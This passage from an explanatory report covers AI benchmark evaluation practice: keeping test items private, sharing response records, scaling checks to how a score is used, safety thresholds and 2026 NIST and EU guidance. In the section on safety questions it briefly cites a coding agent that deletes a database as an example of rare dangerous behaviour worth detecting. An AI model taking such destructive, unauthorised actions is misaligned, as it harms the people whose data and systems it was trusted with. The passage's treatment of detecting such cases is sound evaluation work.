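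Some testers already take strict measures to keep questions private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the prompts for 30 days. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme to test models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

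Another objection is that publishing the data takes work, since testers would have to convert, check and upload the files. A shared format makes this easier, and the researchers point out that nobody has to run the models again because the responses already exist.

Coordination is harder, because someone has to maintain the format, store the data, correct mistakes and persuade others to contribute. The researchers hope that contributors will join because they can use everyone else's data, but they accept that the archive needs long-term funding. A single tester can publish useful records without waiting for any of this.

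### How much checking is enough?

The amount of checking should depend on what someone will do with the score.

| Use | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Rough comparison, such as choosing three models to try | Count non-answers for each model, and read a few dozen responses, including some marked correct |
| Published claim about a capability | Complete the first three steps for every model, gather evidence about the capability named in the claim, and report the uncertainty and all exclusions |
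| Safety threshold | Do all of the above, review every doubtful item that could move the score across the threshold, and decide in advance which way to lean if doubt remains |

In a rough comparison, a few errors in the answer key usually won't eliminate a large lead, but a harness that can't parse one model's answers might.

For a safety threshold, the tester should use the whole range of plausible scores. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches 85% on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the range runs from 80.7% to 90.5%, the model may well have reached 85%, so the developer should apply the safeguards. If a medical model needed 85% before release, the same range would be a reason to wait.

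Some safety questions can be answered without an accurate score. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database, where a few confirmed cases may be enough to show the danger. Because such events are rare, people can check each alarm by hand, so the search should be designed to miss as few real cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

### What standards bodies and testers did in 2026

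Most of the official guidance published in 2026 was voluntary. In January, NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks and asked for comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to choose and run a benchmark, and how to analyse and report the results.

The International Network built on that draft in July. It advises testers to inspect items where possible, compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample, and start with small trial runs. It does not say which checks a tester with little money should do first. For most uses, counting the non-answers is a good first check, because it costs almost nothing and can change a score by many points.

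The Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means a score should reflect the model's ability, apply outside the test, and come out the same when someone repeats the evaluation.

NIST also published a report in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend calculating uncertainty with statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in the scores. They tried the approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and NIST reports that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The approach can't replace a review of the answer keys, because a wrong key can make a question look very difficult.

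Testers' practices varied. Kirgis and colleagues reported that several leaderboards for AI agents, including those for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, had begun to publish full records of the agents' work. Vals AI reported Fable 5's scores with and without the older model's help, while another company, Artificial Analysis, included the older model's answers in its overall score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February after checking it for leaks but before auditing its tasks. It later withdrew the recommendation because of what the audit found.
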